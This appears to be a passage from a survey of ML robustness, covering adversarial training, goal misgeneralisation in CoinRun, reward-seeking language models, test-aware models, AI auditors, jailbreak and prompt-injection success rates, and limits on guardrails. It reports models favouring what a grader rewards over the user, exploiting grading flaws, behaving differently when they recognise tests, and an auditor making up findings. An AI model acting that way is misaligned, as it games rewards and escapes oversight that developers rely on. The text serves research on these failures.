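Each input has one strong cue, which points to the right label 95% of the time and which the attacker can't change. It also has 10,000 faint cues, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and an average of +0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other. Their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so together they identify the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each faint cue by 0.06 can reverse all their averages, so that together they point to the wrong label.

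Suppose a network gets 99% of clean inputs right. The strong cue is wrong for 5% of inputs, so when the faint cues disagree with it, the network must follow the faint cues at least four times out of five. If an attacker reverses the faint cues, they disagree with the strong cue on 95% of inputs. The network cannot distinguish these disagreements from natural ones, so it still follows the faint cues at least four times out of five and is wrong each time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 19%. A network that uses only the strong cue scores 95% with or without an attack, so in this dataset robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points, however good the training.

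The proof is sound, but it does not show that photographs fit its assumptions. People can still recognise most attacked photographs, which suggests that the strong cues in a photograph are usually enough to identify its subject. Pang and colleagues (2022), cited by Bunzel, argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

There is also direct evidence that too little data causes much of the measured loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained one network adversarially on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and computer-generated images.

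| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs only | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| Half generated | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% generated | 94.4% | 73.8% |

The generated images raised clean accuracy by 17 points and robust accuracy by almost as much. A loss of clean accuracy that disappears with more data was not an unavoidable consequence of robustness. The last column slightly overstates robust accuracy because it was measured with a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

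Robust networks are still usually less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' best network for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel is 3.7 points below the best ordinary network. Bunzel could match 184 models to an ordinary design, and in only two tests did any of them beat their match, by at most 0.4 points. Nobody has proved that real photographs require a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but a developer who chooses a robust model today will probably lose some clean accuracy, especially with many classes or little data.

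### Other attacks and natural shift

A robustness score applies to one threat model. Talluri describes a study by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Average results had improved, but when the researchers counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 networks on seven datasets and found that adversarial training usually made them more reliable under random changes to the input. It often did this better than methods designed for that purpose, which kept more accuracy on clean inputs but gave much less protection against attacks.

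Adversarial training gives little protection against natural shift. Even on the video frames where Taori and colleagues found some benefit, it lowered accuracy compared with ordinary training. Much of this drop is explained by the loss of clean accuracy. The average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet would mean a loss of about 9.5 points on ImageNetV2, according to the line that Recht and colleagues fitted. A developer who expects new cameras, hospitals or styles of picture, but no attackers, has little reason to use adversarial training.

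### Robust networks and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks of different designs to see whether adversarial training makes networks classify images more like people do. Some researchers had hoped it would, because it stops networks from relying on patterns that people can't see.

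They created images on which two of the networks strongly disagreed. For each image, they chose a pair of networks and assigned each network a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until each network gave a high probability to its target. The generator kept the results looking like objects instead of noise. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, this produced 1,008 images.

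The final analysis included sixty people, ten of whom judged each image by choosing between the two target classes and rating their confidence. Each network matched people's choices on the images made with it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or on choices that people called certain.

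The average of these figures over all four networks had to be 50%, whatever people chose, because Reznik and colleagues selected the images to make the networks disagree. When two networks give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches a person's choice, and each network appeared in the same number of pairs. The real finding is that no network did better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated choices that followed one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. All four networks scored far lower with real people.

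Networks that weren't used to make an image give better evidence of a general gap, since nothing forces their results towards 50%. On images made with the other networks, the original four matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. On average, one of these models agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of images, while two people agreed on 81.3%. These images were still unusually difficult for robust networks, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

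Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it did not test whether adversarial training affects how closely networks match people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small images in which people tended to side with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

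The networks' behaviour was consistent with their adversarial training, which had taught them to give stable answers within 4/255 of real photographs. The generated images were not limited to that range. Outside it, adversarial training does not directly teach a network where one class should end and another begin. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network will handle unfamiliar images as a person would.

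## The same failures in language models and agents

Distribution shift and deliberate attack cause failures in language models and agents, as they do in image classifiers. An image classifier fails by giving a wrong label, but a language model writes text, and an agent (a program, often built on a language model, that takes a series of actions) can also send messages, edit files or run code. Much of this work has no single right answer, so developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a reward signal scores its results highly. An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong aim, and a capable model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

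### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places.

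The agent still handled the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. Capability failures can cause accidents, but goal misgeneralisation can do much more damage because the agent can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

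"Goal" here describes behaviour, and they give it a formal test. Let p(agent) be the average probability of the observed route under policies that each pursue some goal, and p(device) the average under arbitrary rules that react to what is in front of them. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if reward is low and, on average,

p(agent) > p(device).

On a 20 by 20 grid, the researchers calculated a 99.99% probability that routes to the goal's former location were goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for routes that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

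This is a case of underspecification, since "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. But unlike the ResNet-50 copies, whose scores on pixelated images depended on the random seed, these agents made the same choice whatever the seed. A developer who retrained the agent several times and compared the results would have found no disagreement. Training apparently favours some rules over others that score equally well. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour instead of shape.

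The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training. In a third game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

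Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after practising in the new levels without receiving any reward there. These fixes are easy once a developer knows that the coin's position matters, or has access to the new conditions.

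Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the agent at its critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Another part, the actor, chooses moves. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. This correctly suggested that training had not taught the critic to value the coin.

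The critic's value estimate was a poor guide to the agent's behavior. The estimate peaked just before the end wall, so an inspector might have expected the agent to stop there, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Finding the problem from the critic also required images with and without the coin at different points in a level. Anyone who thought of making those images could have moved the coin and watched the agent play.

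### Models that learn to please their grader

A language model can pick up a similar substitute for its intended goal. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades the answers, and doing the task well is usually the same as doing what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They give an example from late in a model's training. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained some apparently stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

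One answer like this is weak evidence, and a model may treat statements about grading in a prompt as unreliable. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned.

1. Write artificial news articles, textbooks and academic papers in which graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
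3. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

The measure is

grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the other authority prefers it).

If one copy uses the style in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Swapping the preferences matters because reading about a style might make a model use it more often, regardless of who is said to like it.

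Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on what the grader supposedly rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool.

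The researchers tested the measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the AI safety group Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in grading. The gap averaged 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to exploit graders, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the behaviour less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

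Reinforcement learning may not always make models reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one attempt on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

### Why varied training may not help

In CoinRun, more varied levels taught the agent to pursue the coin, but more varied training may also make reward-seeking more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation,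 more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

As a simplified example, suppose that each environment has its own useful habit, which starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Whenever training rewards a strategy, its frequency relative to everything else grows by 1%. The 1,000 training steps are split equally between the environments. Reward-seeking earns reward in every environment, while each habit earns reward only in its own.

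| Environments | Growth of each local habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Habit compared with reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | 10,000 times as common |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | 1.3 times as common |
| 100 | 1.1-fold | 21,000-fold | about half as common |

The numbers are invented, and real habits can also carry over from one environment to another. But the calculation shows why the CoinRun fix might not work here. Moving the coin breaks the link between reward and the right-hand wall, but pleasing the grader still earns reward however many graded tasks are added, because the grader assigns the reward in all of them.

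The o3 experiment fits this prediction but does not test it, because it compared different stages of one run. A test would have to compare runs that used the same amount of computation but differed in how varied their tasks were.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A reward-seeking model may do well on a safety test because it has learned what testers reward, and then behave differently when nobody is grading it. More generally, a test becomes less informative if the model can recognise it. Suppose the model fails at rate t when it treats a situation as a test and at rate u when it treats it as real. If it recognises a share d of tests and mistakes a share m of real uses for tests, then

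failure rate in tests = d·t + (1 − d)·u,
failure rate in use = m·t + (1 − m)·u.

Suppose a model never fails when it identifies a situation as a test, and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it correctly identifies 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests, it fails in 0.05% of tests and 0.95% of real uses, 19 times as often. It would have a 37% chance of passing all of 2,000 independent tests. If it identified every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem. The developer would have to make the tests harder to recognise or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests.

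Højmark and colleagues cite measurements from two 2026 system cards, which are developers' reports on tests of their models. A monitor that Anthropic used to read Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, that model increasingly tracked whether it could earn reward by exploiting flaws in its environment, which can change its behavior.

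The 5% figure comes from training, so it is not an estimate of d, the share of safety tests that a model recognises. Højmark and colleagues point out that awareness of a grader doesn't mean a model will do whatever the grader wants, but they think the findings are consistent with the trend in o3. Several other recent models have reasoned explicitly about their graders during training without special prompting. But a model's written reasoning is not a reliable measure of the problem, because the model can act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it.

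Training a model on the failures found in testing may not solve this either. During grading, a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one with the intended aims. Penalising its bad behaviour might therefore teach it only that the grader penalises that behaviour.

Some developers make testing more thorough by using AI auditors, which question a model over many turns and in many scenarios to look for unwanted behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026) note in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that current auditors often produce unrealistic investigations. They also cite AuditBench, a set of tests for auditors, on which the auditors used in practice largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

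Rosu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train a better auditor, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Their first two ways of scoring it failed because the auditor learned to exploit the grader, either making up alarming findings or reporting conclusions it had not established. Scoring it by comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing hidden in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

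The best version of the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, close to Opus 4.6's 13.1. The auditor trained on models that researchers had given hidden behaviours through written instructions, but it also did well on some harder cases where the behaviours had been added by fine-tuning. Researchers can check the auditor's answer when they have planted the behaviour themselves, but a behaviour that arises on its own in training may be harder to find.

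Testing a model is still useful even if it may recognise the tests. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, a failure is more informative than a pass, because recognising the test would have made failure less likely. A pass is even less convincing if the developer trained the model on the same tests.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers can also choose the text that a model reads. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, an email, or other material that an agent will read while working for someone else. The agent's user may never see the instructions.

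Attacks on language models and agents exploit a model's sensitivity to its input, as attacks on image classifiers do. Image attacks are usually limited to a small change in each pixel, such as 4/255 of its range, but a word can't be changed by a small amount in this way, and an attacker has little reason to keep a prompt close to some original. Success is also harder to define than it is for a classifier, whose label is right or wrong, because a tester has to judge whether a model's reply was harmful or whether an agent's action went beyond its permission.

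*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which prompt-based attacks on agents had a nearly perfect success rate. This rate could mean that almost every attempt worked, or that almost every agent failed at least once over many attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of attempts, as it does with fake traffic signs.

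| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A defence that cuts the success rate from 20% to 1% stops most casual attackers, but someone who can try 100 times will still probably succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the table suggests, and one who repeats a failed method may do worse. Blocking an account after a few suspicious requests can therefore be as useful as making the model harder to fool. Blocking accounts helps less against prompt injection, because a single web page may reach a million agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, about a thousand of them would follow the attacker's instructions.

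Vassilev describes defences that clean the training data, train or monitor the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict what the surrounding software can do. Software restrictions are especially useful for agents, because an agent without permission to send money can't send it to an attacker, whatever it has read.

The success rate of attacks on a defended model also depends on whether the attackers could adapt to the defences. The repaired version of KataGo beat the original attacker every time but often lost to a new one trained against the repaired version. Similarly, a low success rate for a fixed list of known jailbreaks is weak evidence that a language model will resist new ones.

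### A limit based on incompleteness

Vassilev, who works at NIST, argues that no set of guardrails can be completely robust. He adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. He assumes that a policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and that a checker (a program that verifies proofs) enforces it. He also assumes, at first, that prompts can be any length. There are then infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden request without changing what it asks for.

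The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits", and it has four steps.

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one such statement. One could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until it finds a verified one, and outputs that prompt.
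3. This search program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that supposedly no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

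Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The statements that the checker can't verify are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, the theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked every prompt, which no prompt could evade.

Vassilev also gives a version of his proof for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, so failing to verify it doesn't mean that a checker has missed a true statement. With finitely many prompts, a complete list of correct verdicts is also possible in principle, but it would be too long to compile. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.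 Vassilev is right that nobody could test them all, but this is a practical limit, and it applied to image classifiers too.

He recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails to cover them, which is advice that doesn't depend on the theorem. The proofs don't show attackers how to construct such prompts, and each update may stop attacks that worked before.

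### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit for a narrower kind of defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) be a score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt x is, and let τ be the threshold, so that x is safe if f(x) < τ. The wrapper D turns x into D(x). They show that D can't have all three of these properties:

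- **Continuity:** similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The result assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means it is all in one piece.

Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and every other number below 0.5 unchanged, because those prompts are safe. Since the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But f(0.5) = 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

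In this example the failure is as small as it could be. The wrapper can turn every x above 0.5 into 1 − x, which is safe, and then the only prompt it fails to fix is 0.5 itself. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that prompts near such a point stay close to the threshold after rewriting. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and D stretches distances by at most a factor of K, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK · (distance from x to the unfixed point).

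A prompt just below the threshold still counts as safe, so this alone doesn't help an attacker. The proof that some prompts remain strictly unsafe also requires the score to rise much faster in some direction than it falls along the path by which the wrapper moves prompts. In the example above, the two rates are equal and no prompts remain strictly unsafe. The researchers report that the condition held in two of the three language models they tested. In the third they found no unsafe prompts, so the theorem did not apply.

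The researchers checked the mathematics in the proof language Lean, so the remaining question is how well the assumptions describe real defences. Text is made of separate symbols, so there is no continuous path from one prompt to another. The researchers address this by fitting continuous functions through the prompts and by proving another result for finite sets. That result shows that if a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe, it must map at least two different prompts to the same prompt, and so lose information. This loss is often acceptable, because a filter that replaces every dangerous request with the same harmless one loses only the details of the dangerous requests.

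Bhatt and colleagues list many defences that their theorem does not cover, including safety training, changes to the model's design, output filters, human review and classifiers that reject prompts. A developer can therefore avoid the trilemma by refusing some requests instead of rewriting them all, though this will sometimes mean refusing a harmless one.

The theorem is also little help in estimating how common failures are. One of its bounds puts the minimum volume of the band of prompts just below the threshold at V(ε/4L)ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions, V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and ε is the width of the band in units of the score. If ε/4L is 0.1 and there are 100 dimensions, the minimum is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The true volume could be far larger, but even knowing it wouldn't give the failure rate, which depends on how often people send prompts from the region where the defence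 fails. Attackers will look for that region, so developers have to estimate the rate by having skilled attackers try to break the defence.

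## Predicting failures from internal representations

The case for examining a network's internals before deployment depends on whether measurements taken on familiar inputs can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tried to make such predictions for toy language tasks, photographs and a language model's individual answers.

### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the design behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data:

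- **Equal count:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nested:** the counts are equal, and at no point in the string have more brackets closed than opened.

The networks were trained only on strings that satisfied both rules, which they had to accept, and strings that broke both, which they had to reject. A network could therefore get a perfect score by following either rule, which makes this a clear example of underspecification.

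The string)(() separates the rules. The table keeps a running total of opening brackets minus closing ones.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three brackets of each kind, so the equal-count rule accepts it, but the nested rule rejects it because the total drops below zero at the third symbol. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. They tested every network on 1,000 such strings, none of them from the training data, and counted how many each one rejected.

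All 270 networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings. On the separating strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could move a network's score on the separating strings by more than 90 percentage points.

Another 18 networks followed an unintended rule, accepting a separating string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

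### An attention pattern that gave the rule away

A transformer moves information between positions with components called attention heads. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it can see and draws information from them in proportion. Li and colleagues looked at the marker that ends each string, where the network gives its answer, and checked whether the weights there picked out the violations. They called a head hierarchical if there was some threshold t such that

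attention to position j ≥ t exactly when position j is a violation,

or exactly when it is not. On the string above, a head might give the third symbol a weight of 0.4 and every other symbol less than 0.1. To count, a head had to do this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position. No separating string was involved.

None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the separating strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head. Finding a head was therefore strong evidence that a network followed the nested rule, while failing to find one was much weaker evidence that it didn't.

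The researchers had already studied the networks behind those percentages, so they also made predictions for networks they had set aside. The scores below are AUCs for telling nested networks from the rest.

| Basis of the forecast | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with a new combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
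| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same depth and weight decay had already been tested, those settings gave a better forecast than the internal measures. For a new combination of settings, they were almost no help, while the internal measures kept some of their predictive value. A developer releasing a new model is usually working with a new combination. Still, with an AUC of 0.73, the internal measures rank a nested network below one of another kind more than a quarter of the time, and only six combinations could be scored.

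The attention statistics, such as the largest weight and how much attention falls near the end of the string, are also interesting because researchers can compute them without knowing about violations. Searching for a hierarchical head, by contrast, requires already having the nested rule in mind.

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Networks with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary were more likely to get such sentences right, with an AUC of 0.76. All 79 networks had the same settings and differed essentially only in their random seed, so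 the settings could not have been used to predict which networks would succeed.

### Heads that worked against the rule they predicted

A head that predicts a rule may or may not help to carry it out. Researchers test this by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and seeing what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* lists common methods, which replace that part's activations with zeros, with their average over a dataset, or with the activations from a different input. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, which erased any pattern in the attention weights.

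Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by an average of only 0.6%. On the separating strings, it changed much more, rising in some networks and falling in others. The correlation between a network's change on ordinary strings and its change on separating strings was just 0.24, so an ablation test on familiar data would have been a poor way to predict which networks depended on their attention patterns on other inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that compensate for a missing component on familiar inputs but are unreliable on others.

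The direction depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always gave violations more weight, while sign-matching heads did so only if the string ended on a violation and otherwise favoured the remaining positions. Flattening the attention of networks with violation-detecting heads made them follow the nested rule less closely, as one would expect. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it more closely after flattening, so these heads interfered with the nested rule even though they were a sign of it.

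An appendix makes this result less paradoxical. The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the separating strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, the only ones a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on the separating ones. So the heads that made the forecast possible only partly overlapped with those that opposed the rule.

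In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads changed accuracy on the separating sentences by less than one percentage point, so the heads predicted the rule but had no detectable role in it. Li and colleagues describe the stronger reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

### The shape of a class

There is no short list of rules that a network might have learned from photographs, so Chou and colleagues looked for general warning signs of failure, just as doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before they understood the biology.

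In one study, researchers trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 and kept those with similar held-out accuracy, between 88% and 95%. To measure how well each network handled new classes, they froze its weights and fitted a linear classifier to its activations on images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They then tested which measurements made only on CIFAR-10 predicted that classifier's accuracy.

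The most useful ones describe the cloud of points that a class forms in the last layer before the scores, with one point per picture. Suppose we project the clouds for several classes onto a random space with fewer dimensions. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat surface can still separate the classes at least half the time. The theory behind the measurements gives

N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²)),

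where

- P is the number of classes;
- R is the spread of each cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin;
- D is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, with most weight on the points that matter for separating the classes;
- Ψ is the *utility*, between 0 and 1, which is low when the network has compressed the variation within classes without making them easier to separate.

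With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, an effective dimension of 10 gives N ≈ 11. Reducing the dimension to 8 gives N ≈ 9, so the familiar classes become easier to tell apart. Yet Chou and colleagues found that networks with a lower effective dimension did worse on new classes, which they attribute to overspecialisation. A network that only has to tell dogs from cats can discard the information that distinguishes a beagle from a poodle, and a later classifier can't recover it.

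This effect doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that the networks most resistant to attack had class regions with fewer dimensions. They measured regions of pixel space that included images made from noise, whereas Chou and colleagues measured activations on real photographs. The marker is only meant for comparing networks that already do about equally well on familiar data, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds but generalise badly.

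### Choosing between two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues then tried the markers on networks trained by others. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers 20 network designs with two sets of weights each, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers measured the markers for both sets on ImageNet pictures. If one set had higher effective dimension and higher utility, both by more than the measurement error, they predicted that it would do better on new classes. Otherwise they made no prediction. They tested the predictions on nine collections of pictures, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, again with a new linear classifier for each.

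The markers produced predictions for 14 of the 20 designs, which covers 126 comparisons, and were right in 92 of them (73%). Chou and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, which matches 67 of the 180 comparisons for all 20 designs. In the published results for the 126 comparisons covered by the markers, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy won 40 (32%).

| Design | Effective dimension, older → newer | Utility | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on cars | Correct predictions |
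|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (400MF) | 10.98 → 9.16 | 0.933 → 0.914 | 74.1% → 75.8% | 43.0% → 33.5% | 8 of 9 |
| WideResNet-50 | 9.19 → 10.59 | 0.914 → 0.925 | 78.5% → 81.6% | 42.3% → 47.5% | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 → 6.49 | 0.947 → 0.888 | 85.2% → 88.1% | 84.2% → 87.2% | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 → 8.32 | 0.946 → 0.907 | 85.7% → 88.6% | 85.5% → 88.9% | 1 of 9 |

Always choosing the older, less accurate weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), without examining the networks' internals. ImageNet accuracy did so badly here that this rule is a better baseline. The markers gave the same answer as this rule for 13 of the 14 designs, so their whole advantage over it comes from WideResNet-50. Eight of the 14 designs belong to a single family, RegNet, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent.

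However, the markers seem to have produced no prediction where there was nothing to predict, which the simple rule could not have done. For the six designs where they produced none, the newer weights appear to have won exactly half of the comparisons (27 of 54).

The markers failed on the two largest vision transformers, which were also the most accurate networks in the test. The transformers' pairs of weights differ in kind from those of the other networks. Judging by their names, one set had only a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet and the other had all its weights trained further. This can't be the full explanation, because the smaller ViT-B/16 had the same kind of pair and the markers were right about it 7 times out of 9. Whatever the cause, a developer choosing among today's large models should not assume the 73% applies.

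Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%. This suggests that the signal doesn't depend on one particular formula, but also that nobody yet knows which marker to trust for a given design.

The kind of shift matters even more. When Chou and colleagues kept the ten classes but corrupted the pictures with noise, fog or heavy compression, held-out accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern no longer held. A tumour detector at a new hospital still has the same two classes, so it resembles this case at least as closely as the one where the markers worked. The markers also matter less if a developer retrains the whole network for the new task. In that experiment, the two sets of weights ended up performing about equally well, though the older ones sometimes learned faster.

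### Checking one answer at a time

A forecast can also concern a single answer instead of a whole network. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to tell whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, had answered a question correctly. They used five tasks:

- working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object;
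- deciding whether a price falls within a range;
- naming the country a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions (a test called MMLU);
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

For each task, they made two changes that should not affect how to solve it, such as a new currency symbol, misspellings or names in another language. They deliberately kept changes that made the model less accurate.

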